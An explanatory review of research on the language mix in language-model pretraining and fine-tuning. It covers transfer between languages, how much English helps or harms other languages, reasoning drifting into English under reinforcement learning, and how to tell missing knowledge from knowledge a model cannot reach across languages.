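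Training on one language can improve a model's performance in another without the reverse being true. The benefit tended to be mutual for languages with the same family and script, such as French and Spanish, but across all pairs the scores in the two directions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.11). Chinese and Farsi, for example, had very different scores in the two directions.

Most of the scores in the table are estimates. The researchers trained two-language models only for pairs among ten fairly well-resourced languages, which gives at most 90 entries. For the other entries, they continued training a multilingual model on one language at a time, recorded how its loss changed in the other languages, and predicted the transfer score from those changes. The predictions were good for the pairs they could check (R² of 0.85), but those pairs all came from the same ten languages. The strongly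 negative scores of Urdu and Pashto with every other language are therefore less certain than the scores for French.

The comparison is also a poor guide for very scarce languages. It assumes 42 billion tokens of training in the target language, but the dataset has only 770 million unique tokens of Swahili. A developer with so little text would have to either repeat it or add English, and English is more likely to be the better choice when the alternative is repeated text.

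### Starting from a multilingual model

A developer who wants a model for one language can train it from scratch or continue training an existing multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches for eight languages. They started from a multilingual model trained on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages, using a sampling rule that gives large languages similar shares and limits how often the data for small languages is repeated. English made up 5% of the training mix, and most other large languages made up 1.4% each.

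At first, continuing to train an existing model gave a lower loss than training from scratch. Training from scratch caught up after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and did better from then on. The researchers don't explain why. The crossover came later for larger models, and the compute needed to reach it grew with model size N as N^1.65.

For a low-resource language, starting from a multilingual model is clearly the better choice. Reaching even 144 billion tokens would take 187 passes over the Swahili in the dataset, so a Swahili model trained from scratch would probably overfit long before it caught up. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual model, which is fair when someone else has already released one.

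### How much English is too much

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested whether English's large share of the mix harms other languages. They trained models of 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and varied the share of English. They split the non-English part among the other languages with a temperature of 3.3, so *a* was about 0.3.

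| Setting | Non-English tokens | Loss in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total of 100 billion tokens | Fewer as English grows | Stable up to about 40% English, worse from about 50% |
| English added on top | Always 90 billion | Almost unchanged up to 60% English |

At 60% English, the fixed total leaves 40 billion tokens for the other 29 languages, while the second setting leaves 90 billion. English has the same share in both, so the difference in the results comes from the amount of other text. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that more English need not harm other languages if those languages keep enough tokens. But adding the English brings the run in the second setting to 225 billion tokens, which takes 2.5 times as much computing as training on the 90 billion alone.

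The results for other languages are weighted averages, so a small language could do worse without changing the average much. The finding is also limited to whether adding English harms performance in other languages. The gap still grew on a set of ten multilingual tests, because adding English raised the English scores and left the average for the other languages about the same.

English was also a useful partner language for languages outside its own family. In models trained on Slavic languages, or on languages with the Cyrillic script, English helped about as much as Russian as long as the partner language made up no more than half of the mix. Above about 60%, when the other languages had very little text, Russian was slightly better. A combination of English and Russian gave the lowest loss. The order of training mattered little. Models that started with only English, or with a few large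 languages, reached about the same loss in the remaining languages as models that trained on all the languages from the start.

To test the curse of multilinguality, Foroutan and colleagues then raised the number of non-English languages from 25 to 400 in a 3-billion-parameter model, keeping English at 40% of 100 billion tokens. When they sampled the other languages in proportion to their available text (*a* = 1), the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With *a* at about 0.3, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1. They attribute these increases to noisy text from very small languages, which is repeated more often when *a* is low.

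The result at *a* = 1 is weaker evidence against the curse than 400 languages might suggest. At this setting, each language's share of the training is proportional to how much text it has, and the last few hundred languages have so little that adding them barely changes what the model trains on.

### Where the two studies differ

Both studies find that a model's size limits how many languages it can learn well, that adding a language reduces performance moderately, and that training on English helps with many unrelated languages. They seem to disagree about the curse of multilinguality, for which Longpre and colleagues find clear evidence and Foroutan and colleagues find little.

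Much of the disagreement comes from how the experiments were set up. Longpre and colleagues give every language an equal share and compare the result with a model trained on one language, so each new language takes a large part of the budget. Foroutan and colleagues start from 25 languages and protect the share of English. In one version, they also double the number of languages while keeping the number of tokens for the original languages constant. The ATLAS formula predicts only a small change in that case, because the doubling raises the size term by 8% and lowers the text term by 3%, which partly cancel out.

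The findings on language families conflict less than they appear to. For the same amount of pre-training text, a related language may help a lower-resource language more than English does, but English has far more text, and that text is more varied.

Newer experiments support the idea that capacity is the constraint. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that process text as images, and so have no tokenizer, while holding the data and compute for each language fixed. Adding languages still lowered scores on all five benchmarks. Less exposure can't explain the decline, since each language kept the same amount of text. A larger model recovered the losses and scored higher than the models with fewer languages.

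The limit may not be fundamental. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, under its definition of a good multilingual representation, the capacity needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 would take no more extra capacity than going from 1 to 10. The paper still finds the curse of multilinguality in real models, which suggests that training doesn't use the available capacity as well as it could.

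### English as a substitute for missing text

In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest newer evidence on languages with little training data. They treated Arabic as a low-resource language by limiting it to 200 million tokens, and trained about 1,000 models of four sizes on Arabic alone or on Arabic with English.

Adding English to the Arabic training data didn't help the smallest model, which had 150 million parameters, but it lowered the Arabic loss by 5.7% at 380 million parameters and by 12.9% at 1.43 billion. The best share of Arabic in the mix fell from 33% to 10% between those two sizes, because larger models overfit sooner on repeated text and gained more from fresh English.

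The researchers also tested the models on the easier ARC science questions, which they machine-translated into Arabic. The table gives the best scores of the largest models with 200 million tokens of Arabic. The Arabic and English scores may come from different points in training.

| Training text | Arabic score | English score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic only | 33.6% | 29.6% | −4.0 |
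| Arabic and English | 41.4% | 57.7% | 16.3 |

English text improved the Arabic score by 7.8 points and the English score by 28.1. The English score went from slightly below the Arabic score to 16.3 points above it. A developer who tried only to minimise the gap between the two would choose the model that scores lower in Arabic.

The model that scored 41.4% had processed 9.2 billion tokens of Arabic, or about 46 passes over the same text. That is more than twice the 15 to 20 passes at which Sedova and colleagues found the lowest loss, so neither number of passes is a general limit.

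A more even mix isn't always better for small languages. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) tested a model for South African languages with the shares of English and Afrikaans reduced in favour of nine Bantu languages. The more balanced model generally did worse at classifying news and recognising names. On most other tests, both versions scored close to chance, so those results provide little evidence about which mix is better.

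Developers of larger models often test only a narrow range of mixes. Before training Soofi S, a German and English model, its developers compared several mixes in runs of 100 billion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that English made up roughly 90–93% of every mix. From these trials, the developers could learn which German text to use, but not whether the model would have been better with much less English.

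### From loss to test scores

Most of this evidence is about loss, but the gap between languages is in test scores. Loss falls when a model gets better at predicting common word endings, even if it has learned nothing new about medicine or law.

Jeha and colleagues estimated how much more Arabic text an Arabic-only model would need to match one also trained on English. For the largest models with identical settings, it would need 3.2 times as much to match the loss and 8.1 times as much to match the science test score. When the settings were also tuned, the test estimate rose to 13.4 times. That figure comes from a fitted line, and a direct comparison gave a more modest result, with the mixed model scoring within 0.6 points of an Arabic-only model trained on ten times as much Arabic text. The researchers suggest that English supplies facts missing from the 200 million Arabic tokens, and that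 these facts improve knowledge test scores more than they improve the loss.

Within one test and language, loss can be a good predictor of accuracy. Cao and colleagues trained models on different language mixes and predicted their accuracy from their loss in the same language. R² was between 0.86 and 0.996 in nine of ten cases, but only 0.675 for a Japanese test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

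Even so, the best mix depended on whether they chose it for loss or for test accuracy. Across ten languages, the mix with the lowest total loss was 26% English, and a mix with 80.6% English had the highest loss of the nine they compared. But when they chose a mix for accuracy on HellaSwag in five languages, the best one was 95.7% English. Its accuracy averaged 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for equal shares and 25% for guessing. The average includes English, so it could rise while accuracy in another language fell. The differences are also small, and HellaSwag had the most translation errors of the tests in the European collection that Thellmann and colleagues examined.

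The results of Foroutan and colleagues show an even larger mismatch between English loss and English test scores. Two of their models had 25 non-English languages and the same 40 billion tokens of English, and differed only in how the non-English tokens were divided. Their English losses were almost identical, at 2.678 and 2.675, but they averaged 50.1% and 43.2% on the English tests, with margins of about ±1.9.

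None of these experiments shows how the language mix affects the gap in each subject. Foroutan and colleagues combine ten tests into one score per language, and Jeha and colleagues left out MMLU because their models were too small for it. Studies of finished models offer only hints. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a mathematics test in 15 languages, estimates that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. This measures the gap in mathematics, but the models differ in much more than their language mix. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that larger models transfer knowledge between languages better. The gains were clear for films and sports but small for music, where small models already did well.

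The missing experiment would be hard to run with current tests. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) tracked the scores of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters during training. German scores typically changed by 0.6 to 1.1 points from one saved version of a model to the next. On PIQA, a test of everyday practical knowledge, scores changed by up to 6 points in Amharic, 10 in Yoruba and 16 in Igbo. If a new mix improved Igbo scores by 5 points in one subject, the gain could easily go unnoticed.

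## The language mix in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a base model, one that has only been pre-trained, can widen or narrow the gap between English and other languages, depending on which languages the fine-tuning data contains. Much of this data is in English. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues note in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) that the large majority of open datasets of written-out reasoning are in English only. The developers of many large open models don't disclose which languages their own datasets contain.

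### Three kinds of fine-tuning data

The simplest fine-tuning data is a set of instructions with good answers, which the model learns to predict token by token. Developers usually write or generate these in English first, and translation is expensive. A written-out solution to a hard problem can be tens of thousands of tokens long, and one mistranslated step can make the reasoning wrong. A mostly English set could widen the gap between English and other languages in tasks that need a long written answer, such as word problems. It should matter less for questions answered with a single letter.

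Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with a label for the better answer in each pair. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Someone has to read both answers closely to label them, and reliable judges are probably easier to find for English than for Yoruba. Preference training affects tone, helpfulness and when the model refuses, so English-only data could contribute to safety gaps like those described earlier while barely changing arithmetic performance.

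For tasks with checkable answers, developers use reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a question, a program checks them against a stored answer, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Most research on this method uses English problems. The method should mainly affect mathematics, programming and logic, and do little for a model's knowledge of history.

The marking program can also favour a language. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) found that a program requiring an exact match rejected correct answers at different rates in Japanese, English and Chinese. Each wrong rejection discourages a good solution. But when they standardised the final answers as plain numbers, the difference in marking errors disappeared and the accuracy gap stayed the same, so marking did not explain that gap.

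### Measuring the change in the gap

The effect of fine-tuning on the gap is the English gain minus the target-language gain:

change in gap = (English after − English before) − (target after − target before)

Suppose a model's English score rises from 60% to 75% and its Swahili score from 45% to 57%. The model improves in both languages, but the gap between them grows from 15 to 18 points. Here too, the result depends on the measure. The Swahili score rises slightly as a share of the English score, from 75% to 76%, while the ratio of the Swahili error rate to the English one rises from 1.4 to 1.7.

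The starting gap can be misleading if the base model can't follow the answer format. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a small model developed in China, on the lite version of MMLU-ProX. It scored 9.2% in English and 2.4% in Chinese. With up to ten options per question, guessing would earn about 10%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. After reinforcement learning on English problems, it scored 40.6% and 31.6%. The gap grew from 6.8 to 9.0 points, but the starting gap is a poor measure of what the model knew. Worked examples in the prompt, or brief practice with the format in every language, would give a fairer starting point.

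If a developer adds 10,000 Swahili examples to 10,000 English ones and the model improves, the gain may come from doubling the training data rather than from mixing languages. Comparing the result with a model fine-tuned on 20,000 English examples would hold the total fixed and isolate the effect of the mix.

When the total number of examples is fixed, every Swahili example replaces an English one, so a lower English score could come from having less English rather than from a conflict between the languages. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the number of examples per language constant and let the total grow. Their design can show whether adding a language does harm, but it provides weaker evidence that the mix itself causes an improvement.

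### How few examples are enough

Several 2024 studies suggested that a model needs very little multilingual data to follow instructions in many languages. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tuned models on subsets of Arabic, English, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili, and tested them in six other languages, including Czech, Hebrew and Hindi. A few dozen multilingual examples improved instruction following even in languages that appeared only in pre-training.

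That result is about following instructions, and a model can follow instructions well in Hindi but still get the law or the arithmetic wrong. According to Dhaliwal and colleagues, studies from this period that replaced larger amounts of English found diminishing returns, lower English scores and limited benefits for low-resource languages. Open-ended tasks such as dialogue also tended to gain more from multilingual tuning than classification or reasoning did.

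The developers of Aya, a 2024 multilingual model, worked on a much larger scale and used automatic translation to fill gaps in their instruction data. Mofakhami and colleagues later applied the same approach to written-out reasoning.

Researchers have also used preference training across languages since 2024, when She and colleagues used it to align a model's reasoning steps in different languages. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it restored the written reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter Cantonese model but recovered only part of the performance the model had lost earlier. The developers then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended partly on the language and script of the reasoning. Afterwards, their larger model reasoned in Cantonese, and its average score was within 1.20 points of its earlier average. These results cover only Cantonese, so they don't show whether the gap with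 English changed.

### Adding languages to the worked answers

Dhaliwal and colleagues ran 220 controlled experiments on two tasks, using five base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and 22 language mixes. One task was school mathematics, with 10,000 training examples per language. The other was API calling, in which the model turns a user's request into a command for another program. All the languages had translations of the same examples, so adding a language did not add new math problems or API requests.

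The table gives the median gain in points from training on English and one other language instead of English alone.

| Language of the test | API calling | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| The added language | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| A language in neither training set | 3.4 | 1.6 |

Adding a language therefore narrowed its gap with English by roughly 8 points in API calling and 5 in mathematics. Languages outside the training set also improved, but in mathematics they gained less than English, so their gap grew by roughly 2 points. These figures are approximate because the difference between two medians isn't exactly the median difference.

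Including the test language in the training set had a larger effect than increasing the number of training languages. In a regression over all the experiments, including the test language was associated with 8.9 points higher accuracy. Going from one training language to ten was associated with a gain of about 3.6 points, holding inclusion of the test language constant. Once the mix had six or more languages, high-resource languages often did as well without their own examples, but low-resource languages more often still benefited from being included. Only the smallest model showed clear signs of competition between languages, as its API-calling scores slipped after four or five languages.

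The English gain is harder to interpret because the bilingual models trained on twice as many examples. Undertraining is an unlikely explanation for the weaker English-only models, since each run continued for up to six passes over the data and the researchers kept the version that scored best on separate validation questions. Still, a run with twice as many different English problems would have been a stronger test.

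### Reinforcement learning in one language or eleven

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, come closer to holding the total fixed. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on automatically generated puzzles in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 puzzles per step and eight attempts at each puzzle. The puzzles were either all in one language or split evenly among 11.

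The next table shows the average gains, in points, for models rewarded for reasoning in English. The practised tasks are new puzzles of the types used in training.

| Language of the puzzles | Practised tasks, English | Practised tasks, Swahili | Change in gap | New tasks, English | New tasks, Swahili | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 17.3 | +8.6 | 9.1 | 5.9 | +3.2 |
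| Swahili | 20.4 | 32.2 | −11.8 | 6.0 | 7.4 | −1.4 |
| Eleven languages | 23.8 | 20.7 | +3.1 | 8.3 | 6.2 | +2.1 |

Training only in English raised Swahili scores by two-thirds as much as English scores, so the gap grew by 8.6 points. Compared with English-only training, mixing the languages reduced the English gain by 2.1 points and increased the Swahili gain by 3.4. Training only in Swahili narrowed the gap sharply on practised tasks but barely on new ones, so much of the extra Swahili gain seems to be specific to the types of puzzle practised. The researchers ran each setting once, and the program adjusted the difficulty to how well each model did, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

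Leaving out English can also damage skills that the puzzles don't cover. After training on puzzles in a language other than English, three Qwen3 models that had already been fine-tuned lost an average of 12 to 16 points on hard mathematics in that language, while their scores on easy mathematics rose slightly. Training on English puzzles mostly avoided the loss. A developer who drops English to narrow the gap could make the model worse at hard mathematics in many languages.

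Averages over models also hide large differences between languages. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on mathematics problems and tested it on MGSM. The gaps with English, in points, were:

| Training | German | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.9 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Worked answers in English | 14.0 | 38.5 | 57.8 |
| Reinforcement learning in English | 15.0 | 38.3 | 76.3 |
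| Reinforcement learning in German | 10.5 | 27.7 | 75.1 |

Reinforcement learning in English raised the Bengali score from 1.2% to 47.5%, but the Swahili score only from 7.3% to 9.5%. The English score rose from 63.4% to 85.8%, so the gap with English shrank by 24 points for Bengali and grew by 20 for Swahili. The model could probably already read much of the Bengali but failed to reason at length or to put its answer where the marking program looked for it, since English problems are unlikely to have taught it Bengali. It seems to have known much less Swahili before this training.

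Training on German problems led to a higher average score across the ten test languages than training on English problems (71.5% against 62.7%). A second small model also averaged higher when trained on German problems. Huang and colleagues suggest that German grammar may encourage more general strategies. The language the model reasoned in may also help explain the result, because on a harder mathematics test, the model trained on German problems never reasoned in German, even when the question was in German.

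### Why the reasoning drifts into English

Nobody has to reward English for this to happen. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method in these studies, compares several attempts at the same question. In its simplest form, each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = its reward − the average reward of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model attempts a Ukrainian problem four times in English, getting three right, and four times in Ukrainian, getting one right. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.5, which gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The advantages add up to 1 for the English attempts and −1 for the Ukrainian ones, so training makes English attempts more common in the next round.

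In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), Park and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on a Ukrainian translation of GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 82.9% to 0.3%. The same model kept reasoning in Chinese and Japanese when trained on problems in those languages, which suggests that drift away from a language depends on how well the model already works in it.

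Harder training problems can also make a model do less of its reasoning in the target language. A small Qwen model trained on Korean school problems wrote 94% of its reasoning on such problems in Korean, but the share fell to 14.5% when the researchers added harder problems to the training.

Three adjustments kept the Ukrainian model's reasoning in Ukrainian: rewarding it for using the language, sampling its attempts less randomly, and training it on a mix of four languages. All three reduced the gain in accuracy. With the less random sampling, for instance, the model scored 63.5% to 65.6% instead of 70.9%.

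### The cost of reasoning in the user's language

A user who can't read English can't check a solution worked out in English, which is a reason to have the model reason in the user's language even if it may be somewhat less accurate. How much accuracy drops depends on whether the model has been trained to reason in that language.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, changed the language a model reasons in without further training. They started its reasoning with a sentence in the requested language, such as French or Thai, saying it would think in that language. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of reasoning in the requested language from 46% to 98% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but lowered accuracy from 26% to 17%. On the much easier MGSM, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.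 Training a smaller model on as few as 100 examples also made it reason in the requested language more often, but still lowered accuracy.

Longer training reduces the accuracy lost by reasoning in the language of the question. When Dobler and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning in that language, accuracy was on average 1.3 to 4.1 points lower, depending on the model, than when they rewarded reasoning in English. The loss was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French or German. The averages exclude cases where a model almost never used the language initially, since a reward can't reinforce something that never happens. They may therefore understate the loss for the languages in which a model is weakest.

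Mofakhami and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model, on the same problems. One version learned from reasoning in English only, and the other from reasoning in 45 languages. The second version used the language of the question more than 93% of the time on every test. The table gives average accuracy or quality scores for languages other than English.

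| Test | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the user's language |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics (PolyMath) | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| Open-ended writing (MIST-OEG) | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| Instructions with set constraints (Marco-Bench-MIF) | 52.8 | 50.7 |
| Everyday local knowledge (*Global PIQA*) | 72.3 | 70.7 |
| Reasoning about local culture (Macaron-MCQ) | 42.6 | 39.8 |

Reasoning in the local language lowered scores by 7.5 points in advanced mathematics and by under 3 points elsewhere, except in writing, where scores rose slightly. Scores on the advanced mathematics test in English barely changed (17.3 and 16.9), so the switch in reasoning language moved the gap between English and the local language from −1.3 points to 5.8. Questions about local culture did not benefit from reasoning in the local language in this experiment, even though the training data may have contained the relevant facts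 in that language.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from how well models use reasoning written in a lower-resource language, rather than from worse reasoning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) inserted reasoning that models had written in Swahili or Telugu into prompts in other languages. The models usually answered more accurately when that reasoning was first translated into English, although the translation was meant to preserve its content.

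Training a model to reason in a particular language doesn't have to reduce its accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, cites an experiment with a small model in which rewarding only accuracy eliminated reasoning in the intended language. Adding a reward for using that language restored it with no loss of accuracy.

### Bringing out abilities or adding them

Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning does to a model. One view is that it mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training. If so, the gap between languages after fine-tuning depends mostly on what the model had already learned of each language, and a little fine-tuning in a few languages is enough to bring out its abilities in the others.

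This view explains why a few dozen examples can improve instruction following in languages outside the tuning set, and why Bengali scores jumped after training on English problems. It also fits a result from Dobler and colleagues, in which training on puzzles raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on easy word problems from about 33% to 83%, although the training contained no English word problems. The gain was almost the same in the training languages (49.9 points) as in others (49.3), so the model must already have been able to do most of the arithmetic.

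On the other view, fine-tuning adds abilities, and a language with little fine-tuning data gains fewer of them. That would explain why training on Swahili puzzles raised Swahili scores on practised tasks by 32.2 points, while training on Telugu, the next-best language, raised them by only 20.5. It would also explain why low-resource languages gained more from having their own examples in Dhaliwal and colleagues' experiments, and why Tiny Aya's performance fell most in advanced mathematics when it reasoned in languages other than English. Most of those languages had at most 5,000 worked solutions each in its training data, compared with well over a million in English.

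Each view can account for some of the other's evidence. A model could have some Swahili ability that only Swahili practice brings out, which would explain the 32.2 points without any new ability. On new tasks, Swahili training had only a small advantage over English training (7.4 points against 5.9), which suggests that what it added was fairly narrow. A weak result in Swahili may also have little to do with reasoning. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* reports that Qwen3-4B's score on easy Swahili problems rose from 29.3% to 88.0% when the model received an English translation.

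The way reinforcement learning works favours the first view, at least at the start of training. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. The method can only build on answers the model already gets right some of the time, whereas worked answers can show it a solution it would never have produced. A language in which a model almost always fails may therefore need worked answers, or more pre-training text, before reinforcement learning can help.

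## Knowledge that is missing and knowledge that is not reached

A model can get a question wrong in Swahili for three reasons: it may never have learned the fact in any language, it may have misunderstood the question, or it may have learned the fact but answer less reliably in Swahili than in English. A test score doesn't show which of these happened, but repeating or translating the question can.

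| Failure | Most common of many answers in the same language | Question in the language where the model learned the fact | Question with a correct English translation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| It misunderstood the question | Usually wrong | Right | Right |
| It holds the answer but gives it less reliably | Usually right | Right | Right more often, if the model is more reliable in English |

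Knowledge is missing if no wording in any language gets the model to answer correctly more often than it would by guessing. It is unreached if the model fails in one language but answers correctly in another language or with different wording. Nobody can try every wording, so a fact that looks missing may only be hard to reach. A failure can also belong to more than one category. For example, a model that interprets a Swahili question correctly on only half of its attempts is both misunderstanding the question and answering unreliably.

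### Facts from one language's Wikipedia

Studying unreached knowledge requires facts that probably appeared in only one language in a model's training data. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) used articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia and had at least 100 views in 2023. Gemini wrote a question from the opening of each article. Annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added context that a foreign reader would need. The final test has 384 questions, each in its source language (the language of the article) and in the 11 others.

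The overall score is the share of cases that a model answers correctly in both the source language and the other language. The transfer score counts only questions that the model got right in the source language. Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall score of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%, so it did not carry over about a third of the facts it could recall in the source language. Facts transferred more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese.

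Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.5% overall with the question alone, 41.4% when the prompt named the source language, and 47.4% when it gave the article's title in that language. With the relevant passage in the prompt, it scored 94.3%. The model could therefore understand nearly all the questions and write the answers in every language, and its main difficulty was recall. But the passage also contains the names in the question, so the model may have had trouble recognising a name in a foreign script.

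### Biased and unbiased error

One ECLeKTic question, from a Hindi Wikipedia article, is "When was Kreeda Bharti established?" Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the correct year, 1992, when asked in Hindi, but is often wrong in Hebrew. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, distinguish two kinds of error that could cause this. If the model can't connect the Hebrew question to what it learned in Hindi, its guesses could fall anywhere from 1500 BC to the present. This error is biased because the answers don't centre on the Hindi one. If the model is only less certain in Hebrew, the error is unbiased and its answers should scatter around 1992. When the researchers collected a hundred answers in several languages, the averages were close to 1992.

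An average of 1992 is weak evidence on its own, because a model that answers 1982 half the time and 2002 the other half has the same average. When the researchers removed the randomness from Gemini's answers to this question, it answered 1986 every time. They attribute this to a side effect of removing the randomness, which also affects the text the model writes before its answer.

Their mathematical model describes the spread of answers more precisely. Each possible answer *k* has a score *z*ₖ, and the model gives that answer with probability:

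P(*k*) = e^(α*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(α*z*ⱼ)

The number α sets how strongly the model favours the answers with the highest scores. With unbiased error, the scores are the same in both languages but α is lower in the second. With biased error, a different answer has the highest score in the second language. Suppose the scores are 2 for 1992, 1 for 1990 and 0 for 1986. If α is 2 in Hindi and 0.5 in Hebrew, the model answers 1992 about 87% of the time in Hindi and 51% in Hebrew. Choosing the most common of many answers would give 1992 in both languages and remove the difference. If 1986 had the highest score in Hebrew, this vote would make the wrong year more likely to be chosen.

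The model also implies that facts a model is sure of should survive a change of language. If *s* is the probability of the most likely answer in the source language, *m* is the number of possible answers and γ is the α of the other language divided by that of the source language, then under unbiased error:

probability of that answer in the other language ≥ 1 / [1 + (*m* − 1)^(1 − γ) × ((1 − *s*)/*s*)^γ]

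With ten possible answers and γ = 0.5, an answer that the model gives 90% of the time in the source language appears at least 50% of the time in the other language. An answer it gives 99% of the time appears at least 77% of the time.

Piratla and colleagues tested these ideas on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers used ECLeKTic and a version of MMLU in which the answer options are in different languages. The MMLU version covers only English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. On both tests, answers in the two settings grew more similar as the researchers combined more of them. They estimate that about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and 95% of the mixed-language questions show unbiased error.

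### What the 90 to 95% measures

These estimates are less conclusive than they look because they rely on averages. For ECLeKTic, a program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers then compared the average for the source language with the average for the 11 other languages. A question counted as unbiased if the two averages were about as close as those of correct answers. The average for the 11 languages could hide a consistent error in one of them.

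On the mixed-language test, a change in the most common answer counts only as a partial mismatch. If option A falls from 60% to 30% of answers and B overtakes it, the mismatch is 30%. If every mismatch were that size, an average mismatch of 5% would mean the most common answer had changed on about 17% of questions.

Agreement also doesn't mean the answers are correct. A model that gives the same wrong year in Hindi and Hebrew counts as unbiased, and a fact it has not learned in either language creates no gap. GPT-5 mini had the smallest drop of the five models, with accuracy only 3.8 points lower in the other languages than in the source language, but it was wrong on 60% of questions even in the source language.

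The year questions, which make up about 18% of ECLeKTic, provide better evidence because a program can check the answers exactly. When the researchers combined ten answers per question, accuracy no longer differed significantly between the source language and other languages for three of the four models compared. A model's answers also agreed across languages more often for years it was confident about in the source language, as the formula predicts. Some of the remaining biased cases were translation errors, such as the Rock Basement festival becoming "Rock Cellar" in Chinese.

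The reported gains of up to 12 points in overall score came from a different experiment, in which the model received each question with five translations and answered once. None of the translations used the source language or its script. The next table shows accuracy with and without the translations.

| Model | Source, alone | Other languages, alone | Source, with translations | Other languages, with translations | Drop, alone | Drop, with translations |
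|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 57.6% | 54.5% | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 66.9% | 63.7% | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 39.8% | 41.5% | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 65.9% | 62.5% | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 51.4% | 42.9% | 13.4 | 8.5 |

The translations reduced the drop for every model, mostly by raising accuracy in the other languages. They reduce random variation, but they also show the model other spellings of an unfamiliar name. In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.0 models, keeping only the names in their source-language form recovered 60% to 70% of the drop. A model that only partly recognises a name would also give scattered answers, so much of what looks like low confidence could be a failure to understand one word. DeepSeek-R1, which had the 12-point gain, gained 12.5 points when it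 simply translated the question into English before answering.

The translations also didn't help for every pair of languages. When questions from Hebrew articles were asked in Indonesian, or the reverse, the overall score fell for four of the five models, and GPT-5's fell from 46.6% to 31.0%. ECLeKTic has only about 60 questions from these languages, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Piratla and colleagues note that their analysis may apply only to languages that are well represented in the training data.

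### Repeating the question or changing the language

If random variation explained the whole drop, trying other languages should add little to repeating the question. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, compared the two on ECLeKTic:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.4% |
| One attempt with written reasoning in the language of the question | 44.6% |
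| 13 such attempts combined | 50.6% |
| One attempt in a language the model chose | 53.1% |
| 13 attempts in languages the model chose | 59.3% |

Written reasoning accounts for 6.2 points of the 20.9-point gain, repetition for another 6.0, and the choice of language for the remaining 8.7. Random variation is therefore a substantial part of the problem, but one attempt in a well-chosen language did better than 13 attempts in the language of the question. Better ways to combine those 13 attempts might narrow the difference, since at least one of them was right for 71.6% of questions, though that figure includes lucky guesses.

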